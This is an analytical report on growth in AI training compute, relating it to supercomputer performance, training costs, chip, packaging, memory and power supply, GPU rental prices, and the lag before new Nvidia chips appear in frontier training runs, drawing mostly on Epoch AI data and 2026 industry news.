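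*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, and fits trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they started. Their performance on 16-bit numbers grew 2.5× a year, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing about 1.6× a year. Speed per chip rose faster than the 1.38× a year for AI chips in general, probably because the largest systems use the leading chips. The fastest machine on the Top500 list of conventional supercomputers improved only 1.45× a year between 1994 and 2023.

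Companies' systems grew 2.7× a year, faster than those of governments and universities. The companies' rate rises to 3.0× if each system is rated at its fastest number format, which counts the speedup from moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Multiplying that by the 1.4× annual increase in training time gives 4.2× annual growth in training compute, the same as Epoch AI's direct measurement for the period since 2018.

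Pilz and colleagues also calculated the computing speed that the largest training runs needed, by dividing each run's compute by its duration and an assumed utilization of 40%. That speed grew by 3.4× a year, which, combined with longer training times, implies that training compute grew by 4.8× a year. The difference between 3.0× and 3.4× could easily be due to chance. The two methods put growth in training compute between 4.2× and 4.8× a year, a little below 5× but within Epoch AI's interval of 4× to 6×. These estimates are not fully independent of Epoch AI's figures, because they use its data on models and training times.

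The comparison also bears on the first view, because it found that throughout 2019–2025 the largest company supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. Developers need some of this extra capacity for experiments, but the biggest runs were still well below what the biggest machines could have done. However, a widening lag behind the hardware should have made the margin grow, and it stayed roughly constant or, if anything, shrank.

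This evidence is limited because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. The data also show again that comparing record-holders is unreliable. Colossus, xAI's system, which led in March 2025, was a little over 50 times as fast as Summit, the United States government machine that led in 2019. That is growth of only about 1.9× a year, compared with 2.5× for the top ten, because Summit was far ahead of the trend when the period began.

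### Paying for the difference

Extra chips and longer runs both cost money, so growth in spending is another measure of how far training compute has outpaced hardware. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of 41 models that ranked among the ten largest when they appeared. They found that the cost of the final training run had risen by 2.4× a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0× to 2.9×).

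They did not charge each run the full price of its hardware, because the developer can use the chips again. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year as better ones arrive, and charged the run for the value lost while it lasted:

hardware cost of a run ≈ value of the chips at the start × 0.32 × training time in years

The 0.32 is the instantaneous rate that produces a 28% loss of value over a full year. Under this rule, a 90-day run on new chips costs about 8% of their purchase price, plus electricity. The estimated cost of training GPT-4 is then $40 million, although the hardware would have cost about $800 million to buy. The difference matters when estimating how much a developer must raise before it can begin training.

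As a check, Cottier and colleagues priced the same kind of runs at the rates cloud companies charge to rent chips. Individual costs were about twice as high, but the growth rate was nearly the same, at 2.5× a year. Google doesn't sell its in-house chips, so their cost had to be estimated. Leaving those chips out raised the main growth estimate to about 3× a year. Epoch AI now puts growth in training costs at 3.5× a year.

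Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in spending shows how much more compute each dollar bought.

| Series | Growth in compute | Growth in spending | Compute per dollar | Share due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest models (Epoch AI; Cottier and colleagues) | 4.2× | 2.4× | 1.75× | 61% |
| Leading AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) | 2.5× | 1.9× | 1.3× | 70% |
| Frontier language models (Epoch AI) | 5× | 3.5× | 1.4× | 78% |

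The periods do not match exactly, especially in the top row, where the compute series starts in 2018 and the cost series in 2016. Spending still accounts for most of the growth in all three rows. The 1.4× for language models is close to the recent 49% annual improvement in chip price-performance, so rising budgets and cheaper computation are together enough to explain fivefold growth. Cost estimates like those of Cottier and colleagues are calculated from chip-hours and prices, not from developers' accounts, so they share some errors with the compute estimates.

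In the extreme case, money could have replaced a decade of hardware progress. Epoch AI's *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* estimates how large a training run would have been possible in 2012 with an unlimited budget and the GTX 580, the gaming card used to train AlexNet. The simulator accounts for the time chips lose passing data to one another, and it gives a limit of 1e26 FLOP for an efficient three-month run, using 16 million cards. The work would have to be split 1,024 ways across the training data, 32 ways across successive layers of the network and 512 ways within each layer. At about $300 each, the cards would have cost around $5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 20,000 A100 chips used to train GPT-4 cost $400 million, which is about half of Cottier and colleagues' figure because it leaves out servers and networking.

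The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* concludes from this that the old cards would have cost about ten times as much as modern hardware. That overstates the difference in chip prices, because Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-4 is 2e25 FLOP, a fifth of the simulated run. A fifth of the cards would have cost about $1 billion, or 2.5 times the price of the A100s. The ratio is so small partly because gaming cards are cheap and, in the simulation, are busy for more than 80% of the time they could usefully run.

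The true cost would have been much higher. Millions of cards with 3 GB of memory each need far more servers, cabling and electricity than 20,000 modern chips, and Epoch AI had to guess some of the card's properties, including how quickly it could exchange data. The simulation also assumes that 16 million cards could have been manufactured and delivered for one project. It still shows that no physical limit of the chips prevented a run on the scale of GPT-4 in 2012, and that a large budget could have bought far more than AlexNet's two cards. Much of the later growth in training compute came from developers' willingness to spend more.

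### The missing models of 2026

The estimates are weakest for the newest models. Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. If training compute grew 5× a year, the largest model from the summer of 2026 should have needed about five times as much compute as Grok 4. Either no company had trained such a model, or one had and outsiders could not estimate its compute.

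Outsiders have to look for large models indirectly. To find models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed releases from companies known to have enough hardware, then searched public leaderboards for other models that scored as well as known large ones. This method can indicate that a model is large, but not how large. Sevilla and colleagues had already listed undisclosed corporate models as one possible reason for the slower compute growth they saw among the largest models after 2016. They also listed the 2020–22 chip shortage, budget limits and the difficulty of building large clusters.

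OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times numbers that put its training at nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 1e27. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar unofficial guess of 1.3e27 FLOP for another 2026 model, which it calls "probably Mythos 5", from Anthropic.

A test that Epoch AI ran in 2024 offers one way to judge these numbers. It started from GPT-3 (3e23 FLOP, May 2020) and projected the training compute of the largest later models, assuming growth of 4× and 5× a year. Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra fell between the two projections. The last two rows extend the test to later models.

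| Model | Release | At 4× a year | At 5× a year | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1e25 | 3e25 | 2e25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4e25 | 8e25 | 5e25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4e26 | 1e27 | 5e26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 2e27 | 7e27 | just under 1e27 |

Grok 4 fits the trend. GPT-6 Astra falls below it, at about half the slower projection and a seventh of the faster one. The fivefold rate therefore has less support after 2025 than before, but this is not enough to establish a slowdown. The Astra figure is rounded and secondhand, estimates for closed models can be wrong by a factor of ten, and another company may have trained something larger. The Times figures also put GPT-1 at 18 quintillion calculations in 2018. Growth from GPT-1 to Astra averages about 9× a year, while growth from GPT-3 to Astra averages about 3.6×. The same company's flagships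 can therefore appear to grow much faster than the general trend or somewhat slower, depending on where the series begins.

Growth in training compute may also have slowed because developers are using more of their chips for experiments. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the large companies have been putting much of their compute into comparing training methods before they commit to a long run. A March 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* concludes, from evidence that emerged when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public, that final training runs account for a minority of research and development spending on compute. Cottier and colleagues had earlier assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run.

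Nearly all the measurements in this section count only the final training run, so they miss such a shift. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes one example. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, because the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

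## The view that chip supply sets the pace

The third view holds that chip supply sets the pace of training compute. Jones recognized in 2020 that Nvidia's output would limit how soon anyone could train a model 100 times larger than GPT-3. Smaller transistors make each chip faster, and larger budgets let a developer claim more chips, but neither leads to a larger training run until the chips are built, installed and powered. Transistor progress and growth in training compute are therefore connected through the output of finished AI systems, and neither drives the other directly.

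### A formula that starts from the factories

The last section divided growth in training compute into growth in spending and growth in price-performance. In an online discussion of how growth might slow after 2028, a commenter proposed a different division, which starts from the production of silicon:

training compute = FLOP/s per unit of chip area × area of AI chips produced × share of those chips in one run × training time

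Multiplying the first two factors gives the computing speed of all the AI chips produced. The share reduces that to the chips one developer uses for one run, and the training time converts speed into a number of operations. For the next three years, the commenter expected performance per area to grow by 1.35× a year, the area produced by 1.65× and the share by 1.5×, with no change in training time:

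1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5 ≈ 3.3

Smaller transistors directly affect only the first factor, which accounts for about a quarter of this growth on a logarithmic scale. Larger production accounts for about 40%, and the rising share for about a third.

Another participant had reached 3.55× a year by multiplying growth in spending by growth in price-performance. The two methods have to agree if all the inputs are right, because they describe the same chips. The results are close, so the two sets of guesses are consistent, but both could still be wrong.

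The commenter did not expect chip production, or a single run's share of the world's chips, to keep growing so fast. AI chips took only 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced production, so they had spare capacity to expand into, but it can be used up only once. A single run's share also has a limit. If that share stayed fixed while production grew 1.3× a year and performance per area grew 1.2×, training compute would grow by about 1.56× a year, doubling every 19 months instead of every 7.

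The other participant objected that a company's own revenue and funding determine how much it spends on a training system, so the world's total chip output has little effect on the decision. This is a fair point while the largest run uses a tiny share of the world's chips. It is weaker when other customers have already reserved most of the coming output, because a developer with enough money may still have to wait.

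### Chip sales and computing capacity

Epoch AI uses companies' revenue, reported prices and analysts' figures to estimate how many AI chips they have sold, then adds up the chips' computing power. Its 90% intervals usually span about a factor of two. It is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed shipments for two generations of chips, and least confident about Amazon's in-house Trainium chips.

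According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. By the end of 2025, cumulative sales had reached roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, about three times the total a year earlier. That figure includes chips not yet installed and chips already retired, but retirements make little difference because about two thirds of the capacity was sold in 2025.

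The installed base has recently grown faster than quarterly sales because the surge of 2023 made each later year's sales large relative to all earlier sales. This effect fades with time, and if sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the installed base must eventually grow at the same rate. Its growth seems to be slowing toward that rate. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022. The figure for 2025 was about 3×, and the most recent, in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is 2.6× in a year.

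These rates allow a rough check of the commenter's formula. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year and training time 1.4×, so the computing speed of the largest runs has grown about 3.6× a year. If the installed base of chips grows 3× a year, the share of it that one large run uses must rise by about 1.2× a year. The commenter expected the rising share to contribute more and chip production less. On the measured figures, growth in the installed base accounts for about two thirds of the growth in training compute, as the third view would predict. However, the rates cover different periods, and the match doesn't show whether chip supply drove training compute or the reverse, since chip makers expanded because developers and cloud companies ordered more.

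Spending figures imply nearly the same growth rate as sales figures. The large cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, and price-performance has improved by 49% a year. At those rates, the companies can buy about 2.5 times as much computing power each year (1.7 × 1.49).

Nvidia's results are consistent with this view. Its data center revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of this, up 71%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Sales to smaller AI cloud providers, industrial companies and other businesses nearly tripled, to $47.5 billion.

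In October 2026, Epoch AI saw some evidence that growth in chip sales was slowing further. The slowdown was not statistically significant, and it might have been a lull before Nvidia began selling Rubin, its chip generation after Blackwell. Later figures suggest that it was a lull. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. The total computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, while the number of chips rose by about 65%.

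Money could still become the limit before factory capacity does. Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. *Semicon China 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that Mario Morales, a strategy executive at the chip designer AMD, used lower figures at an industry conference: $447 billion for 2025 and $650 billion for 2026, a rise of 45%. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that five large cloud companies would spend more on new equipment and buildings in the third quarter than their operations brought in. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same rate.

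### Why one component can hold back the rest

A finished AI chip contains several pieces of silicon. The logic die, cut from a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply it with data. Advanced packaging joins the pieces. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the logic and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. TSMC makes the logic dies for most leading AI chips and does the packaging, while SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die leaves the factory about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before.

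Every finished chip needs a logic die, packaging and memory, so the scarcest of these limits how many chips can be made. If suppliers can provide logic dies for 10 million chips, packaging for 6 million and memory for 5 million, only 5 million chips can be made. A new manufacturing process that doubles the speed of each logic die would double total computing power if the memory on each chip stayed the same. But a chip that calculates twice as fast also needs data twice as fast, or it will spend more time idle. If designers respond by doubling the memory on each chip, there is only enough memory for 2.5 million chips, and total computing power stays the same.

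Nvidia's designs have moved toward the second case. Its B300, a Blackwell chip, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 on the H200, a late Hopper chip. Better transistors still get more arithmetic out of each package and memory stack, but they cannot increase the number of either.

In 2025, the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory supply, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic production. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on output. Its supply estimates imply that the four companies used about 400,000 advanced logic wafers (12% of 3.2–3.5 million) and more than 520,000 CoWoS wafers (90% of 580,000–625,000). Packaging took more wafers because an interposer has to be large enough to hold both the logic and the memory.

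Logic was easier to get because phones, personal computers and networking equipment use the same advanced wafers. AI chip designers could outbid the makers of those products instead of waiting for a new factory. HBM and CoWoS go almost entirely to AI chips, so there is hardly anyone to outbid, and more supply has to come from new equipment.

The scarcest component has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's output. TSMC's capacity, in wafers a month, grew quickly:

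| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth over the year (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |

By the end of 2025 the designers' share of CoWoS had fallen to roughly 80–85%. The wafer counts overstate the increase in finished chips, because packages are getting larger. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC now mass-produces packages 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once. For 2028, TSMC plans packages 14 times the exposure area, with up to 20 stacks of HBM. Each would use more than 2.5 times as much wafer area as a current package, so TSMC would have to expand just to make the same number of packages.

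Advanced logic may become scarce next. Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometer process, and AI chips will take a larger share of that process's capacity than they did of older ones. The process grew from 25% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, which is consistent with this, although some of the growth came from phones. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer work, which suggests that it cannot build new factories fast enough to meet orders.

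### The memory shortage

As packaging became easier to get in 2025, HBM replaced it as the main limit. According to Epoch AI, new American export controls at the end of 2024 closed off the Chinese market, a major buyer, which left more HBM for American designers. But those designers moved to chips with more memory while raising production, and by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly all of the supply. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

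In its results for the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix, the largest supplier, reported long-term agreements for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028, and expected demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030 (SK hynix, 2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its HBM and ordinary computer memory (DRAM) are "effectively sold out" through 2029. Demand for SK hynix's HBM is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

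Sellers have reason to predict a shortage, since the prospect encourages customers to sign early and pay more. The claim that everything is sold through 2029 also counts orders still under negotiation. Signed contracts and buyers' behavior are better evidence. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. A company would be unlikely to commit this much if it expected memory to be plentiful on the open market.

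Memory prices are rising too, but price matters less to AI developers than supply. Analysts at Macquarie expect HBM prices to more than double in 2027, according to UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026). Epoch AI has estimated that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to produce, half of it for memory. Doubling the memory price would add about $3,200 to the cost of a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Most buyers could afford that, but even at higher prices, suppliers can't produce more memory until they have built more production lines.

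### Electricity

A finished chip also needs a building with enough power and cooling. Morales warned that electricity, not silicon, might be the final limit on AI. He expected demand to reach about 700 gigawatts by 2030 and facilities to cost roughly $25 billion a gigawatt. The total would be $17.5 trillion, or more than 17 years of AI capital spending at about $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI estimates that AI now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. The forecast is therefore better read as what unlimited demand would require than as a prediction of what companies will build.

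Others treat power as one limit among several. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia listed power and grid connections alongside memory, other components and chip manufacturing. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think. The computing capacity of the largest single data center has kept growing since then, and in June 2026 Epoch AI found that this record had doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3× a year, faster than chip sales.

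For 2026, the evidence for a memory shortage is much stronger than the evidence for a general power shortage. Companies are reserving memory years ahead, and they would have little reason to do so if power were the tightest limit everywhere, because they could not switch on the chips that use it. Power shortages can still delay particular sites, and they could become more widespread as the number of chips grows.

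### Rental prices

Rental prices are another way to tell whether chips are scarce. Older chips should become cheaper to rent as newer ones arrive, unless customers want more computing than all the chips can supply.

In 2026, rents rose instead. The H100, by then an old chip, went from slightly under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August, and the B200 from slightly under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, according to UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), which cites the data company Silicon Data. By mid-October, H100 transactions averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised price was 29% higher, so part of an apparent rise can come from comparing earlier transaction prices with later advertised ones.

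Other figures for the year are less consistent. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, using data from Ornn Data that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, gives increases of 143%, 111% and 54% for those chips, and 9% for the older A100. The Russian report may have mixed up two measures, because Asianet Newsable gives the same range, 9% to 143%, for how far rents stood above the level expected if each chip lost its value evenly over six years.

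The timing of the rise in rents is also uncertain. In the Ornn data, most rents fell in the first quarter and began to recover in April and May. Yet Galabov said in April that the cost of Nvidia computing time had risen about 48% in recent months, and in May Epoch AI put the increase for the year at about 30%. These sources cover different chips and providers. All of them show rents well above their January level by the autumn, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the chip and the index.

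The rise in rents for older chips is evidence against one reading of the first view, that developers are slow to use chips already on the market. If they were, owners would have idle chips and would cut prices to attract customers. The higher rents suggest that customers are using nearly everything available. This does not contradict Cannell's original argument, which concerned a generation of chips that Nvidia had yet to sell.

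Rents are weaker evidence about training. Much of the new demand comes from people using AI products, and in May Epoch AI estimated that this demand was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. A large developer may also hold its chips under an older fixed-price contract, so a rise in hourly rents does not immediately make its next training run more expensive. But a shortage of chips for serving users can leave fewer for training, because the same chips can often do both. OpenAI scaled back Sora, its video generator, in early 2026 to free computing power for its main services, according to Broadband Breakfast. A developer that must ration chips among its products will find it harder to set aside a large cluster for months of training.

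### How long new capacity takes

The usual reply to predictions of a shortage is that high prices lead suppliers to expand. The packaging shortage supports this, since TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Chip supply was a limit during that time, but it also grew in response to demand, and within two years packaging was no longer the scarcest component.

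Competitors can add capacity too. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that Intel offers its own packaging technology, EMIB-T, and is preparing to expand production for customers' 2027 products. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, hinted in October that TSMC would help customers who chose Intel and then could not get enough capacity.

Factories for logic and memory take longer. TSMC is building and equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with four or five in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. It plans to spend $60–64 billion on expansion in 2026, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports, and analysts expect $75–90 billion in 2027. UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) and Hardwareluxx's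 *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) report when some of the new capacity should arrive:

| Expansion | Expected date |
|---|---|
| SK hynix's M15X memory plant at full capacity | End of 2026 |
| TSMC's second factory in Arizona starts production | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity more than doubles | During 2027 |
| TSMC's additional 3-nanometer factory in Tainan starts production | First half of 2028 |
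| TSMC's second factory in Japan starts 3-nanometer production | 2028 |

Data centers take similarly long to build, about two years for a gigawatt-scale site. Supply can therefore stay largely fixed for a year or two after a sudden rise in demand. At 5× a year, training compute would grow 25-fold in two years, so even a temporary shortage could hold the largest runs well below their earlier trend. Developers can avoid some of the delay by ordering ahead, as Nvidia has done with memory. Some customers have offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and their lithography machines, according to Epoch AI.

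The long lead times also make suppliers cautious, because a factory ordered during a boom may open after the boom ends. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quotes Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, as saying that chip makers "would feel it quickly" if the largest buyers slowed their spending because of funding costs or a decision to develop AI more slowly. The article appeared shortly after several leading American AI companies faced calls to slow down. If they did, most of the factories already under construction would probably still open, and budgets rather than chip supply would set the pace of training compute.

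## How long hardware takes to appear in training runs

After leaving the factory, a chip has to reach a data center and run for months before it contributes to a finished model. Cannell described the result as a delayed graph. The growth rates rule out a delay that stays constant over a long period, but new chips can still take years to reach large training runs. The release dates of chips and models show roughly how long this takes.

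### A delay that cannot stay fixed

Suppose training compute grows by a factor of c each year, and some measure of hardware by a factor of h. Training compute is L years late if it has only now reached the level that the hardware reached L years ago. If the delay starts at L₀, then after t years it is

L = L₀ − t × (ln c / ln h − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio ln c / ln h is the number of years of hardware growth that equal one year of training growth. The delay stays constant only if this ratio is 1, which requires c = h. With training compute growing fivefold a year and transistor counts doubling every two years, the ratio is 4.64. Five years of training growth then equal about 23 years of Moore's Law, and any initial delay shrinks by about 18 years in that time.

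The result depends on the hardware measure. The growth rates below are from Epoch AI, except the one for transistor count. Training compute is assumed to grow fivefold a year in every row.

| Hardware measure | Growth per year | Hardware growth equal to five years of training growth | Time until a three-year delay disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.41× | 23 years | 10 months |
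| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 20 years | 12 months |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 years | 4 years |
| Installed base (2025) | 3× | 7 years | 6.5 years |

A training run's delay behind hardware lasts longest when hardware is measured by the total supply of chips, which grows partly because factories make more of them. Cannell's evidence was the peak speed of a single chip, which has improved at about the same rate as transistor counts. By that measure, a three-year delay in 2022 would have disappeared in 2023. His description would have fit the decades before 2010 better, when training compute doubled about every 21 months and a three-year delay behind transistor counts could have lasted more than 20 years.

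The formula also needs a starting delay, which depends on the year in which we treat training compute and Moore's Law as level. If that year is 2010, training compute was 39 years ahead of Moore's Law by 2022, assuming growth of 4.4× a year. If it is 2020, the lead was only about seven years, assuming growth of 5× a year. We could equally assume that training compute was three years behind in 2022.

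### How old the chips are

Chip age avoids this problem because it is the time between two dates. In 2023, a student research project collected 746 training runs from existing databases and kept the 95 with enough information, since most records gave no training time. The project was testing a model of how long a training run should last. The model assumes that developers buy the most cost-effective chips available, but they often did not. The average run used a chip that was 2.54 years out of date. The average was almost the same for runs longer than 100 hours, and rose to 3 years for runs above 1e20 FLOP.

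The project estimated that using old chips roughly doubled the cost of a given amount of computing speed. This fits the model's assumption that price-performance improves by about 32% a year, which compounds to a factor of about 2 over the chips' age of 2.54 years. At the recent rate of 49% a year, chips of the same age would raise the cost by a factor of about 2.75. Both figures use purchase prices, so they overstate the loss for a developer that already owns the old chips and would otherwise leave them idle.

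Developers also had practical reasons not to wait for better hardware. A new chip came out every one to two years, and most training runs were much shorter than that, so postponing a run by a few weeks rarely got them a better chip. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the project that hardware improved in jumps that were too unpredictable to plan around.

These results describe training in general better than they describe frontier models. GPT-3 used about 3,000 times the 1e20 FLOP threshold, so many of the project's "large" runs are small by frontier standards. The largest developers may not train on three-year-old chips even if a university group does.

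Epoch AI measured when developers stopped using chips to train the largest models. For each chip design, it calculated the time between the chip's release and the publication of the last top-ten model that used it. For the V100 and later designs, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. For seven older designs, the median was 2.6 years.

The 3.9-year median is based on only five designs. Epoch AI left out any design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, since developers might use it again. This excludes chips that have been used for a long time and are still in use, so it may make the median too low. Publication dates have the opposite effect, because a model usually appears weeks or months after its training ends. Epoch AI also could not identify the chips used to train some frontier models, but it thought only nine of those models could affect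 the results.

The two studies are compatible because the project measured the age of chips in a typical run, while Epoch AI measured their age at last use. If developers used a chip for large models at a steady rate from 1.5 to 3.9 years after its release, its average age in those runs would be 2.7 years. That is close to the project's averages, although the two samples contain very different models.

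The largest clusters have also continued to rely on older chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, including all of the top seven, still used mainly Hopper chips in December 2025. By then, the newer Blackwell chips provided nearly twice as much installed computing power as Hopper chips. A developer could therefore have bought mostly new chips while its largest cluster still ran on the previous generation.

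### From announcement to a large model

Cannell's argument depends most on when developers begin to use a chip. Nvidia announced the A100, an Ampere chip, in May 2020, when it was already shipping. Microsoft and Nvidia used A100s to train Megatron-Turing NLG, a large language model they presented in October 2021. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, the A100 was nearly three years old and Nvidia had already announced its successor.

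Nvidia announced the successor, the H100, in March 2022. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) gives two dates for the start of its mass deployment, around January 2023 and around May 2023. One of the first frontier models to use it was Inflection-2, which Inflection AI announced in November 2023. Meta used 16,000 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024. xAI used 100,000 for Grok 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, and released it in February 2025.

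Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 and began selling it in quantity around the start of 2025. The main Blackwell system for large training runs was the GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips in one rack. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had completed a large training run on it. Nvidia says OpenAI used both Hopper and GB200 systems for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and only GB200 systems for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026.

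Nvidia has an interest in advertising its newest product, and "trained" can refer to different stages. A developer first pretrains a base model on a large body of text, then trains it further on particular tasks. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes it as the company's first complete retraining in over a year. If so, GPT-5.3-Codex was probably built on an earlier base model, and Nvidia's statement may refer only to the later training.

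GPT-5.5 is therefore a better candidate for the first OpenAI model pretrained on Blackwell. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* says that the company trained it in Abilene, Texas, at a site with GB200 systems, but one outside observer has argued that OpenAI used Abilene only for the later stages of training. There is less doubt about the scale of GPT-6 Astra. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that training it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, all Blackwell.

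| | A100 | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2020 | March 2022 | March 2024 |
| In volume | 2020 | First half of 2023 | Around the start of 2025 |
| Early frontier model | Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | Inflection-2, November 2023 | GPT-5.2 (partly), December 2025 |
| Months after announcement | 17 | 20 | 21 |
| Later, larger run | GPT-4, March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
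| Months after announcement | 34 | 35 | 30 |

In each of the three generations, frontier models began to use a new chip about a year and a half after its announcement, and much larger runs followed after two and a half to three years. "A few years" is therefore a fair description of how long a new chip takes to reach the largest runs.

The precise figures deserve less weight because they depend on which models count as early or large, and because they measure the delay until each model's release, which can come long after training. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 after training ended, so GPT-4's real delay was about 28 months or less. Three generations are also too few to tell whether the delay is growing, as it would be if training compute were falling further behind.

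### Where the months go

Production time alone does not explain the delay between a chip's announcement and the release of models trained on it. Nvidia took 10 to 14 months after announcing the H100 to produce it in quantity. The A100 had no such wait, but Megatron-Turing NLG, which was trained on it, still appeared 17 months after the chip's announcement.

Delivery and installation add a few months. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts working one or two quarters after its sale. CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware after delivery. By late 2025, it had cut this to weeks. The delay between sale and use can be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, before the cloud company receives them.

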